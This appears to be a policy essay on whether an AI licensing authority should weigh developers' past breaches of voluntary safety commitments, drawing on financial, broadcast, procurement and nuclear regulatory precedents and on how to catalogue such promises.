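# Past breaches of voluntary safety commitments as evidence of AI developer unfitness

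## What a licensing authority would be asked to decide

Since 2023, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems have made voluntary public commitments on safety. They have kept some and missed, rewritten or dropped others. Several American politicians now want AI companies to hold a licence or charter, and an official handling the applications would soon have to decide how to weigh the broken commitments.

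An imaginary company applies for a licence to release a new model, and the model's test results look sound. Two years earlier, the company promised a safety report with every major release, but one came out four months late. It also promised to stop training if a model crossed a certain danger threshold before the safeguards were ready, then announced a new policy without that promise. In spring its website included a pledge to give outside testers early access, but the company had removed it by autumn without telling anyone. The company replies that it had no legal duty to do any of this, that the report did appear, and that it changed its policy openly because it had learned better. The authority must decide whether to refuse the licence.

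### Testing the model and testing the company

A licence is a public body's permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. For advanced AI, a developer would need a licence to train or release a model above some level of capability, and a licensing authority could grant it, refuse it, or grant it with conditions. The authority would naturally examine the product, asking whether the model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a power company's network, and whether the safeguards prevent this.

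In a fitness test, which lawyers often call a fit-and-proper test, the authority judges whether the applicant's integrity, competence and record make it suitable to hold the licence at all. Banking and broadcasting regulators have long applied versions of this test. In July 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charters national banks in the United States, refused a charter to a subsidiary of the payments company Wise. The proposed managers had not shown enough competence, according to Mondaq's *The OCC's "Wise" Decision*, and many of the regulator's worries came to light when Wise's American business settled with several states over its money-laundering controls.

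A licensing authority would have reason to assess the developer even if its model passes testing, because a test covers only one version of the model on the days of the test. Afterwards the developer changes the model, adjusts the safeguards, admits new customers and runs unreleased versions internally. The authority would see little of this directly, and for much of it would have only the developer's reports and its promises about what it will do next. How well the developer has kept earlier commitments on the same subjects therefore seems relevant.

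A past breach of a voluntary commitment may be weaker evidence of unfitness than it looks. Wise's trouble concerned legal duties, whereas a missed voluntary target shows how a company treats a standard it chose and could abandon at will. The same company may behave quite differently once a regulator can fine it. Comparing developers by their breaches is also awkward, because a developer that never made a commitment cannot have broken one.

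### What the developers promised

The oldest of the main instruments dates from July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments at the White House. They promised:

- to have people inside and outside the company attack their models in search of flaws before release, a practice that engineers call red-teaming;
- to share information about risks with governments and with one another;
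- to guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft;
- to encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities;
- to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images;
- to publish reports on the abilities and limits of each significant new model;
- to give priority to research on social risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
- to build systems that help with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

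The list covered only models more powerful than the best then available, and the companies meant it to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force. An official scoring a company against the list could easily find out whether it had published a report on a given model, but would struggle to establish that it had failed to give research on bias enough priority.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, are firmer. The signatories included companies from outside the United States, such as Zhipu AI from China, Mistral from France and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework, which anyone could look up, by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless adequately reduced, and explain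 what the company planned to do as a model approached them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below the threshold. The companies chose their own thresholds, and they could withhold details that were dangerous to publish or too commercially sensitive.

A safety framework is a published document in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will apply when it finds them. Some developers had one before the Seoul summit. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the summit. They all work in much the same way. The developer names a capability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and describes the level at which it would become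 dangerous. It tests its models against that level as they improve. Once a model reaches that level, the developer is supposed to have matching safeguards ready, such as tighter security around the weights or filters on what users can obtain, and to hold the model back if those safeguards are not ready.

Companies' own safety frameworks contain the most specific promises in the record, which makes breaches easier to identify. These promises are also the easiest to change, because each company edits its own framework. Some American states have begun to give such frameworks legal force, so a recent one may no longer be purely voluntary.

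The latest large voluntary agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, between President Trump and six AI companies (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces the wording of its four "layers of controls and audits". Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their makers intend) during training and deployment, and to make sure that they do not hack into systems "in unintended ways". An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator are each to check that these controls work. The reports go to an independent committee of the board, which must make sure that any problems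 found are fixed.

The accord has no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard noted in *US AI accord*, so a company could choose a lenient auditor or a narrow test and still claim to have done what it signed. But the signatories said they were committed "regardless of whether this is required of companies" and acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law, so any of them would find it hard to argue later that the accord was only an aspiration.

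Other texts are harder to class as promises. On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published ten principles for responsible AI at an event with King Charles III. Representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended, according to Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. Attending the event is weaker evidence of a commitment than signing the principles would be, and an authority would need a rule for distinguishing the two.

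### Where licensing stands in December 2026

No general licence that depends on an AI developer's fitness appears to be in force anywhere. In the United States, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters, the president has formally disclaimed the idea. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It set up a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The order also told officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Under section 3(c), none of this authorises "a mandatory governmental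 licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

*Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) describes a leaked May draft that already contained that clause, along with a 90-day access period. Trump still called off the signing because he feared the draft "could have been a blocker".

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. OpenAI objected to making this process a "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), but it complied, and by 8 July the administration had reportedly cleared a broad launch. The progressive Center for American Progress concluded from these events, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De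 Facto Licensing System*, that the framework is voluntary in name only. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached much the same view in *What Should Be Done* (2026) while the events were still under way.

Just Security published the opposing case. The order creates no licensing system, on this argument, and could not lawfully have done so without an existing statute behind it or a new one from Congress, and the courts would quickly stop any attempt. The two sides are partly talking about different things. Just Security's point concerns what the order authorises, whereas the critics point to what officials did by other means, and export controls have a statute of their own. For June and early July, "de facto licensing" seems a fair description: one company had to withdraw its models and another waited for a yes. Whether it still fits is difficult to say, because the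 administration had not published the framework by mid-October, as Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so these are not two independent critics.)

Even if this is licensing, on paper it licenses the product rather than the developer. The order bases decisions on a model's cyber capability, and nothing in it makes a developer's record of promises relevant. But officials who decide company by company, under rules that nobody outside can read, could be judging the company as well. The Center for American Progress raises that worry about Anthropic, which has been fighting the Defense Department in court over being designated a "supply chain risk". A government that intends to weigh a developer's character should put in writing how it will do so.

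The most developed proposal for an open licence comes from Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State. On 1 October she proposed requiring every AI company to hold a federal charter, modelled on national bank charters, to do business in the United States (Jayapal's office, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI*, 2026). Her National AI Charter Act is a framework and not yet a bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). A new authority would charter companies worth less than $1 billion, and Congress would have to approve larger ones. The government would test high-risk systems before release. Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and each charter would need reapproval after ten years.

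Neither Broadband Breakfast's summary nor Jayapal's own article in The Capitol Forum, *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), mentions an applicant's past conduct as a criterion for granting a charter, though the framework's full text could still include one. Jayapal's article and the press coverage both describe penalties for misconduct under the charter. The government would shut down companies that do not comply, and executives could face criminal consequences for "reckless or repeated offenses". Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* adds that a company could lose its charter for especially egregious acts. The ten-year reapproval would be a natural time to review a company's record, but by then that record would mostly concern legal duties rather than voluntary commitments. Since every leading developer is worth far more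 than $1 billion, Congress would vote on their first charters, and members could presumably give old promises as much or as little weight as they chose.

A second licensing proposal, the Ban Superintelligence Act, would have a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence issue permits for work on "advanced" AI, with its secretary deciding what counts as advanced. Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders back the bill. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that developers would have to open their data centres and computer systems to the secretary. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and individual employees could be banned from the industry for ten years. The ban resembles a fitness rule because it disqualifies people from future work for past conduct, but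 it would apply only to defying the department, not to breaking a voluntary commitment.

Under the Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, a federal official would license independent auditors, and large developers would have to hire one to examine them twice a year, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The official would then assess the fitness of auditors rather than developers.

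The November 2026 elections improved the prospects for AI legislation in general more than for licensing. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and a 56–44 Senate majority, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* notes that Democrats agree on the need for guardrails but differ on licensing and chartering. Most bills will also need 60 Senate votes and the signature of a president who has opposed binding safety mandates. Proposals on standards, audits and incident reports have more momentum. Lau and colleagues describe a rewrite of one of these, the FRONTIER Act, that would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Members of both parties support bills requiring developers to have a risk framework, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation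 In The New Congress* (2026). Compulsory frameworks therefore look more likely than licences in the next two years.

### Three questions in one file

"Should the authority refuse?" bundles together three questions that call for different evidence.

*Did a breach happen?* A breach is a failure to do what a commitment required while it was in force. The imaginary applicant's late report is a breach if "with every major release" meant on the same day. If the company says the phrase meant something else, this is a disputed reading, in which both sides accept the dates but disagree about what was promised. Dropping the pledge to stop training was a revision, which is an announced change that applies from then on. It was not a breach unless a model had crossed the line before the announcement. The pledge that disappeared from the website is a silent withdrawal, and may also be a breach if the company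 turned testers away while the pledge was in force. Officials can settle most of these questions with old copies of web pages, dates and the company's answer.

To decide what a breach shows about a developer, the authority has to judge its materiality, or how much the failure mattered to safety or to people who relied on the promise. A four-month delay on a minor update matters little, but the same delay on a model that can break into a bank's computers matters much more. A serious lapse might be the fault of one overworked team that the company has since reorganised, or it might reflect how management treats every inconvenient rule. An official can't tell which from the dates alone, and would need evidence about the causes, what the company did afterwards, and how other developers behaved in the same position.

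*What should follow?* Even a proven pattern of serious breaches does not require the authority to refuse a licence. It might grant the licence on condition that the company accepts an outside auditor, or record the breaches and take no action. A refusal harms customers who depend on the company, and may send them to a rival that promised less. The decision also depends on whether the statute lets the authority consider conduct that broke no law. The applicant's defence that it owed nobody anything is relevant here, and perhaps to what the breach shows, but not to whether the report was late.

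## How existing licensing authorities weigh past conduct

Some regulators give more weight than others to past conduct that broke no law. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which licenses financial firms, can count a breach of a non-binding industry code against an applicant. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, mostly ignores conduct outside its own rules until a court or another agency has ruled on it. Government contracts aren't licences, but the American and European rules on who may receive them set out in great detail when a bad record should disqualify a firm.

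### Fitness in British finance

A British firm needs the FCA's permission for regulated business such as investment advice, and must meet several "threshold conditions" to get it. One of these, set out in the FCA's *COND 2.5 Suitability*, requires the firm to be "a fit and proper person having regard to all the circumstances". The circumstances include the skill and honesty of its managers, its connections with other people, and whether and how it has complied with the FCA's requests for information.

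The FCA's guidance adds more specific factors, such as convictions, past investigations, and licences that another body refused or revoked. Officials may also ask whether the firm has been "open and co-operative" with every regulator it has dealt with. Nothing on the list automatically disqualifies a firm. If a firm has been investigated, for example, the FCA considers the firm's role and the outcome.

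Officials have wide discretion in judging whether a firm is fit, but little once they conclude that it is not, because suitability is a condition of the permission. Under an earlier version of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the applicant had to "satisfy the Authority" that it was fit and proper. That wording is gone, but the FCA must still ensure that a new firm will meet the condition, so in practice an applicant that leaves serious doubts unanswered should expect a refusal.

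People who hold senior posts in these firms face a separate test. The law firm Saunders' *Will I pass the Fit and Proper test?* explains that the employer must be satisfied that its candidate is fit and proper before it asks for the FCA's approval. The criteria are in the FCA's *FIT 1.3 Assessing fitness and propriety*, last updated on 1 September 2026. A breach of the financial rules does not automatically make someone unfit. The FCA considers whether the person was dishonest, knew that the conduct was a breach, caused harm, held a senior position, repeated the breach, and has since dealt with the cause. It has no fixed cut-off for old conduct, although the passage of time "may lessen the weight" of a breach.

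The part of the FCA's criteria most relevant to AI developers covers behaviour outside regulated work. Such behaviour may show that someone is unfit if it would break the rules when "repeated in the role for which they are being assessed", and if there is a material risk that they will repeat it. Suppose an AI licence requires a safety report with every major release. A developer that voluntarily promised the same reports and repeatedly failed to deliver them would breach its licence if it did so again. The FCA wrote these criteria for people rather than companies, so an AI authority would be adopting only the reasoning, which seems sound for both.

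The FCA warns employers not to assume that someone who misbehaves in private will do the same at work, and a "remote or speculative" risk of this is not enough. Repeated breaches may still raise doubts about whether a person will follow the rules, even when each would be irrelevant alone. By that standard, six late reports might be considerable evidence of unfitness, even if one late report on a minor model would be very weak evidence.

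Under the FCA's *FIT 2.1 Honesty, integrity and reputation*, officials also consider whether a person has been "candid and truthful" in all dealings with any regulator. An applicant that gives a false account of an old breach could therefore do itself more damage than the breach did.

The FCA accepts that an employer looking into someone's private life will often rely on convictions or on the findings of a court, regulator or similar body, but it does not commit to relying only on such evidence itself.

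### The FCC waits for a ruling

American law lets the FCC consider an applicant's "character" when it licenses a station. In the 1970s and early 1980s, the agency could consider any type of misconduct, and the Broadcast Law Blog describes "extensive examinations" of matters unrelated to broadcasting, from foreign bribery to discrimination.

In 1986 the FCC narrowed its review of past conduct to concentrate on breaches of communications law and of its own rules and policies. Other misconduct counted only if it fell into a few categories and another body had already ruled on it, according to the court's summary in *Contemporary Media v. Fed. Commun. Comm'n* (vLex). The policy left out even murder, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. FCC chairman Alfred Sikes thought the policy went too far, and wrote that there was "no scarcity of law-abiding citizens" who wanted to own stations. Later in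 1990 the FCC decided that any felony conviction would be relevant.

The US Federal Communications Commission still requires a ruling before it considers misconduct outside its field in a licensing decision. Mere allegations are not enough, even when they have led to an indictment. The policy allows one exception, for misconduct "so egregious as to shock the conscience and evoke almost universal disapprobation".

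In *Arm & Rage, LLC* (2023), an FCC judge applied the policy to a small radio station in Tennessee. The station's owner, Joseph Armstrong, had been a state legislator. In 2007 he bought cigarette tax stamps, and after the legislature raised the tax he sold them at a profit of about $330,000, which he left off his federal tax return. In 2016 a jury convicted him of filing a false return but acquitted him of conspiracy and tax evasion. The FCC's Enforcement Bureau wanted to revoke his company's licence.

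The burden of proof depended on how the case began. A licensee with a felony that asks for something, such as a renewal, must show that the felony is not disqualifying. When the FCC tries to revoke an existing licence, as it did here, the burden is on the FCC. The Bureau therefore had to prove that Armstrong was more likely than not unfit, a standard known as preponderance of the evidence.

The judge considered eight factors: whether the misconduct was wilful, frequent, recent and serious; whether managers or owners took part; what they did to correct it; the licensee's record of following FCC rules; and whether the wrongdoer had reformed. Armstrong had acted wilfully, and the offence was serious because the FCC, like the tax authorities, depends on people reporting truthfully about themselves. But he had done it only once. Thirteen years had passed since the offence and seven since the conviction,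 and he had completed his sentence and changed his accountant. The judge also considered his reputation in Knoxville and the station's service to its listeners. She found that the felony did not justify revoking the licence.

The Bureau had asked the company to identify any other years in which Armstrong left income off his tax returns. The judge refused the request because it amounted to asking the company to audit itself for offences that nobody had established, and would have undermined the rule about rulings. An AI authority that asked applicants to list every promise they had ever broken would probably meet the same objection.

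The parties also argued about late paperwork. The Bureau counted 22 breaches of the FCC's reporting rules, including a report of the conviction that arrived 13 days late. The company replied that it had checked the 2020 renewal applications of every AM station in Tennessee and found that at least one in three reported similar errors. A count of breaches is weak evidence of unfitness unless it is compared with other licensees' records.

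The FCC has a ten-year limit on considering past misconduct, but it explained in a later case that the limit covers only misconduct related to its own rules. It can consider a felony of any age, though the time since the felony can still help the licensee.

An AI authority that strictly copied the FCC would have almost no breaches of voluntary commitments to consider, because the FCC generally counts only adjudicated findings, which are conclusions that a court or regulator reached after the accused could respond. Few such findings concern promises that nobody could enforce, though a consumer-protection case could produce one. The FCC's exception for conduct that shocks the conscience would hardly cover a late safety report.

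I don't think an AI licensing authority should copy the FCC's rule exactly, however, because only one of the rule's two justifications applies to AI. The first is that the FCC has no special knowledge of tax fraud, so it sensibly leaves that to the criminal courts. But no court or agency is obviously better placed than an AI licensing authority to decide whether a developer tested a model as promised. The second is fairness to the accused, which applies just as much to AI developers. The authority could provide that by holding its own hearing.

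### Contracts with governments

Before an American federal agency awards a contract, an official must find that the contractor is "responsible". The Congressional Research Service's *Responsibility Determinations Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation* describes responsibility as "an attribute of the contractor", whereas price is an attribute of the offer. The same distinction applies to an AI developer and its model.

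To get a government contract, a company must have, among other things, a satisfactory performance record and a "satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics" (*9.104-1 General standards*). The company carries the burden of proof. If an official sees no clear indication that it is responsible, the official must find that it isn't, and it doesn't get the contract. This rule is in both the old text and the government's 2025 rewrite, which the law firm Schwabe compares in *Part 9—Contractor Qualifications* (2025).

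Officials must presume that a company is not responsible if it is, or recently has been, seriously deficient in performing a contract. Older failures don't trigger this presumption, and the company can rebut it by showing that the causes were beyond its control or that it has taken appropriate corrective action. Officials also consider an affiliate's past conduct where it might reflect on the company, so a business can't avoid its bad record just by bidding through a sister firm.

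Officials cannot find a company responsible or irresponsible solely because it has no relevant history. For AI, this rule would protect a new developer that has never made any commitments, but it would also stop that developer from presenting an empty record as a good one.

The rewritten rules are in use, although the government has not finished codifying them. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9* has required the department's officials to apply them since 17 February 2026. The June proposals to codify the wider overhaul, described in Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026), covered many parts of the regulation but not Part 9.

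A finding of non-responsibility denies a company one contract. Debarment is much harsher because it bars the company from new federal contracts generally, usually for up to three years. The burden of proof therefore shifts to the agency, which must establish a cause. This can be a conviction or civil judgment for an offence such as fraud, or a serious failure to perform government contracts, proven by a preponderance of the evidence. It can also be any other cause serious enough to affect the contractor's present responsibility. Even then, debarment is discretionary, and its purpose is to protect the government rather than to punish.

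The debarring official must also weigh circumstances that make the case better or worse. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Improving Consistency Between Procurement and Nonprocurement* (2025) clarified which of these can apply to individuals, and directed officials to set a deadline when they invite a contractor to submit material in its defence. In March the FCC (2026) added a milder remedy, the Limited Denial of Participation, to the debarment rules for its funding programmes. It applies to less serious misconduct that still warrants some restriction.

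A broken voluntary promise doesn't fit easily into these rules, because the presumption against a contractor concerns contracts, and the main causes for debarment concern offences and contracts. A critic of an AI company could invoke the general standard of "integrity and business ethics", which is wide enough to include lawful conduct. But an official applying it to a missed public target would need to explain why the miss shows a lack of integrity rather than too much optimism.

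In the European Union, Article 57 of Directive 2014/24 sets out when a public buyer must exclude a company and when it may choose to. The buyer must exclude a company that has a final conviction for certain crimes, including corruption, fraud, money laundering and terrorist offences, or that a binding decision has found to have failed to pay taxes. The discretionary grounds are broader and include breaches of environmental and labour law, serious misrepresentation to the buyer, and significant or persistent failures under an earlier public contract that led to termination, damages or a comparable sanction. Member states can make the discretionary grounds mandatory.

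The ground for exclusion that could cover a broken safety promise is "grave professional misconduct, which renders its integrity questionable". The buyer has to demonstrate this "by appropriate means", but need not wait for a court's judgment. In the *Forposta* case of 2012, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted similar words in an earlier directive. It held that professional misconduct covers any wrongful conduct that damages a company's professional credibility, not only breaches of its profession's ethical code. *Grave* misconduct normally requires wrongful intent or fairly serious negligence, and the buyer has to assess the particular case instead of excluding the company automatically.

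A developer that published a testing promise its managers never intended to keep might well meet that description, but one that published its results four months late because its evaluation team was short-staffed probably would not. The directive also limits how long a company can be excluded and lets most companies regain eligibility by fixing the cause, a process lawyers call self-cleaning.

### When the promise was never binding

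British financial regulation offers the clearest answer to the developer's defence. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) may count breaches of codes of practice and "relevant industry standards" against a firm. It gives the example of the Non-Investment Products Code, which sets good-practice standards for wholesale dealing in foreign exchange, bullion and similar products. The FCA considers the status of the code and the nature of the breach, including "whether a firm has flouted or ignored a particular code".

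The FCA can count a breach of a standard that was never law, but it distinguishes between respected and obscure codes, and between firms that fell short and firms that didn't care. A safety framework that a developer's board adopted and its executives cited to legislators would have a higher status than a line in a blog post. The imaginary applicant's late report might be a lapse, but turning away outside testers while still advertising early access would look much more like flouting its commitment.

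The FCA has since gone further and formally recognised some voluntary codes. An industry group writes a code for a market or activity that the FCA doesn't regulate directly, then asks the FCA to recognise it. The FCA checks, among other things, that the code sets suitable standards of conduct. In June 2019 it recognised the FX Global Code, for foreign exchange, and the UK Money Markets Code. Both had by then replaced the Non-Investment Products Code in their markets.

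A recognised code remains voluntary. Its effect comes from a separate, binding rule that staff of authorised firms must observe proper standards of market conduct. That rule can apply to their work in unregulated markets too. Someone who follows a recognised code can cite this as evidence of having met the rule. Departing from the code does not automatically break the rule, and the FCA does not enforce the code line by line, but the person may have to justify the departure.

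An AI authority could use the FCA's technique by adopting a general duty to manage severe risks properly, then recognising the Seoul commitments, or a successor to them, as evidence of what proper management involves. This would work less well for the individual frameworks, because each belongs to one developer, whereas the FX Global Code sets one standard for a whole market.

Operators of American nuclear power plants often write to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) offering to do something that no rule requires, such as inspecting a component more frequently or changing a training course by a certain date. If an operator agrees to or volunteers a specific action in writing, and the document is on the NRC's official file for the plant, the promise is called a "regulatory commitment". It is not legally binding, but the NRC expects the operator to keep track of it and to follow a procedure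 before changing it.

That procedure comes from the industry. The Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, set it out in a 1999 guide called NEI 99-04, which the NRC endorsed the following year. An operator that wants to change a commitment goes through a series of questions:

1. Does some other legal procedure already govern the change? If it does, the operator uses that procedure.
2. Could the change significantly affect safety? If it could, the operator should take the matter to the NRC before going ahead.
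3. Why did the operator make the commitment? It may have been restoring compliance with a rule, answering a formal NRC request or preventing an accident from recurring, or the NRC may have relied on the commitment when it approved something.
4. Who needs to know? Depending on the earlier answers, the operator tells the NRC before the change, includes it in a periodic report, or simply keeps a record of its reasons.

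NRC guidance has provided for audits about every three years, in which staff check a sample of a plant's commitments to see whether the operator carried them out and handled any changes properly. If an operator has failed to keep a commitment, the NRC can issue a Notice of Deviation, which is milder than a notice of violation. The NRC then asks the operator to explain in writing what it has done or will do to correct the problem, and by when. If a commitment is so important that the NRC would want to approve any change in advance, its staff are supposed to make it a condition of the licence.

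The nuclear system allows quite a lot of revision to commitments but very little unannounced withdrawal, so it would treat the imaginary developer's three old promises differently. The regulator would ask the developer to explain the late report. The developer could still drop its pledge to stop training, but it would first have to consider the effect on safety, and probably discuss it with the regulator. Its worst failure would be removing the pledge on outside testers from its website without assessing the change or telling anyone about it.

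### What an AI authority could borrow

An AI authority could adopt the lists of factors more easily than other parts of existing licensing practice. The FCA and the FCC developed their lists separately for very different industries, and both consider whether the conduct was deliberate, serious, repeated and recent, and whether the people responsible have put it right. An AI authority has no obvious reason to use different factors.

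The nuclear precedent gives weaker support for judging AI developers by their past promises than it first appears to. A plant operator makes its commitment to the regulator in writing, knowing that the regulator may rely on it and check it later. AI developers made most of their promises to the public, or to governments that had no power to license them. When companies made the 2023 White House commitments, no American authority had told them that these might count in a later licence application. The 2026 accord is closer to the nuclear model because it includes outside checks, but nobody has said that it will affect a licence either.

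Fitness tests routinely cover what an applicant did before it dealt with the regulator, so lack of warning isn't a complete defence. The FCC considered Armstrong's false tax return even though he filed it years before he owned a radio station. But he knew at the time that filing it was a crime, and the firms that the FCA judges by an industry code could at least find out in advance that the code might count. A developer that made a hopeful promise in 2023 had no comparable notice, which seems a good reason to give the promise less weight but not to ignore it. An authority could solve this problem for future promises by announcing which ones it will track and how a developer should report a change.

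The precedents also offer little support for refusing a licence over a broken promise alone. The NRC asks for an explanation when a licensee misses a commitment. The FCA treats a breached code as one consideration among many. The FCC found that a felony did not justify revoking a station's licence, and its judge stressed that revocation shuts a station down.

Who should carry the burden of proof in the first round of AI licences is a harder question. At the FCC and in American procurement, a company generally has to prove its fitness to get something new, while the government has to prove unfitness to take away something the company already has. The leading AI developers would fit both situations, because they would be applying for a first licence while already running businesses on which many customers depend. A refusal could shut down products that had been lawful the day before. If a statute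 required a licence without assigning the burden of proof, the question would have to be settled in the first contested case.

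## Listing what a developer has promised

The quickest way to start a file on a developer would be with the failures that journalists have already reported. For example, four major developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to open their systems for testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) repeats Politico's report that three of them had still not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024.

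An official who starts from news reports of three apparently broken promises has only a reporter's summary of what the companies agreed to, and can't tell whether it covered every model, by what date, or on what terms. Someone who already knows about a failure will also tend to read the original wording as forbidding it. This method also leaves out the promises that companies kept, so nobody could say whether the three failures came from four promises or four hundred, and developers that reporters rarely cover would seem to have broken none.

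The authority should list the promises using the same search rules for every developer, and close the list before anyone checks whether the promises were kept. It can add a promise found later if it records in the file when and why it did so.

An authority should also disclose how thoroughly it searched. *Lab Statements on AI Governance*, by Wei, Moulange and colleagues, collected public statements by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and noted that the search took nine person-hours. Readers can therefore see that a statement may be missing only because nobody found it. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' commitments*, a public list of developers' promises, asks readers to send in any that are missing. An authority could likewise invite additions to a draft and let each developer correct its own entries.

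### What each entry records

Each entry in the list needs the exact words of the promise, the date and version of the text, who made the promise and to whom, the promised action, the deadline or trigger, any conditions, and any clause that lets the developer change the promise.

The exact wording of a promise matters because summaries tend to make it sound broader than it is. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* points out that the White House promise on marking AI-generated content apparently doesn't cover text, so a company that leaves its chatbot's essays unlabelled has not broken it. The default voices of AI assistants are also exempt.

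Whether a promise applies can depend on which version is used. The July 2023 commitments covered models more powerful than the best then available from anyone. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers models more powerful than the best from the company making the promise. Only the September wording would have required a company to publish a report on a new model that was more powerful than its own previous best but not more powerful than the leading companies' models.

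One numbered commitment may also contain several promises. The same document includes a commitment to report on each significant new model, covering safety evaluations, limits on appropriate use, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. If all of that is a single entry, an official has to mark the whole commitment as kept or broken even when a report covers three of the four topics. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company includes AI systems in the scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It still concludes that future commitments need clearer definitions and some means of public verification. Splitting also increases the number of possible breaches, so officials must split every developer's promises by the same rule.

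### The Seoul promise, taken apart

The strongest promise in the Seoul commitments of May 2024 is in paragraph IV, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces with the rest of the text. "In the extreme", the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The condition follows: "if mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". An official could enter it like this:

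| Field | Entry | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Date and version | 21 May 2024, original text | Anyone |
| Made by | Sixteen companies; others joined later | Anyone |
| Made to | No recipient named; Britain and South Korea announced it | Open to argument |
| Action | Do not deploy the model | Anyone, for a public release |
| Action | Do not develop the model | Mostly the company alone |
| Trigger | Mitigations cannot keep risk below the company's thresholds | Depends on the company's judgement |
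| Condition | Applies to frontier models only | Largely anyone |
| Right to change | Approaches "may evolve", with public reasons | Anyone can look for the reasons |

Even the easy rows, such as the date and the recipient, need some care. The log on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials added organisations on 7 February 2025. Nvidia is one of the later signatories, so an official who dated its promise to May 2024 would hold it to nine months of obligations it never had. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, considers the recipients to be the two governments and "the public at large", according to its press release in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). The choice of recipient could affect materiality, since it bears on who was entitled to rely on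 the promise.

The trigger is the hardest part because the company sets the threshold, estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards, and decides whether better safeguards are possible. Because "cannot" is a demanding condition, a company with poor safeguards could say that it was still improving them and that the extreme case had not arrived.

The preceding sentence in paragraph IV is more useful to an official. Companies must set out processes for continuing "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". An outsider may be unable to prove that an assessment was wrong, but an official could establish whether the company made one before release, who signed it and what it concluded. The text also requires that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", so a company may already have fallen short if nobody could measure its threshold.

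The public may not see those facts, because companies can withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive details. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) examines how that exception fits with the duty to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate". Companies should still give their home governments more detail, again "as appropriate", so a licensing authority might obtain an assessment that journalists could not.

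METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps an index called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists six signatories that had published no safety framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Without published thresholds, an official can't say when these companies should have stopped, so the promise worth checking is their promise to publish a framework.

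The clause that lets the companies change the promise is in the preamble, well away from paragraph IV, so a hurried official could miss it. It allows their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to evolve if they publicly explain why. A developer could argue that this covers the promise not to deploy, which is in paragraph IV. A critic could reply that the companies may change how they manage severe risks but not whether they manage them. The inventory should record the clause and leave that argument for later.

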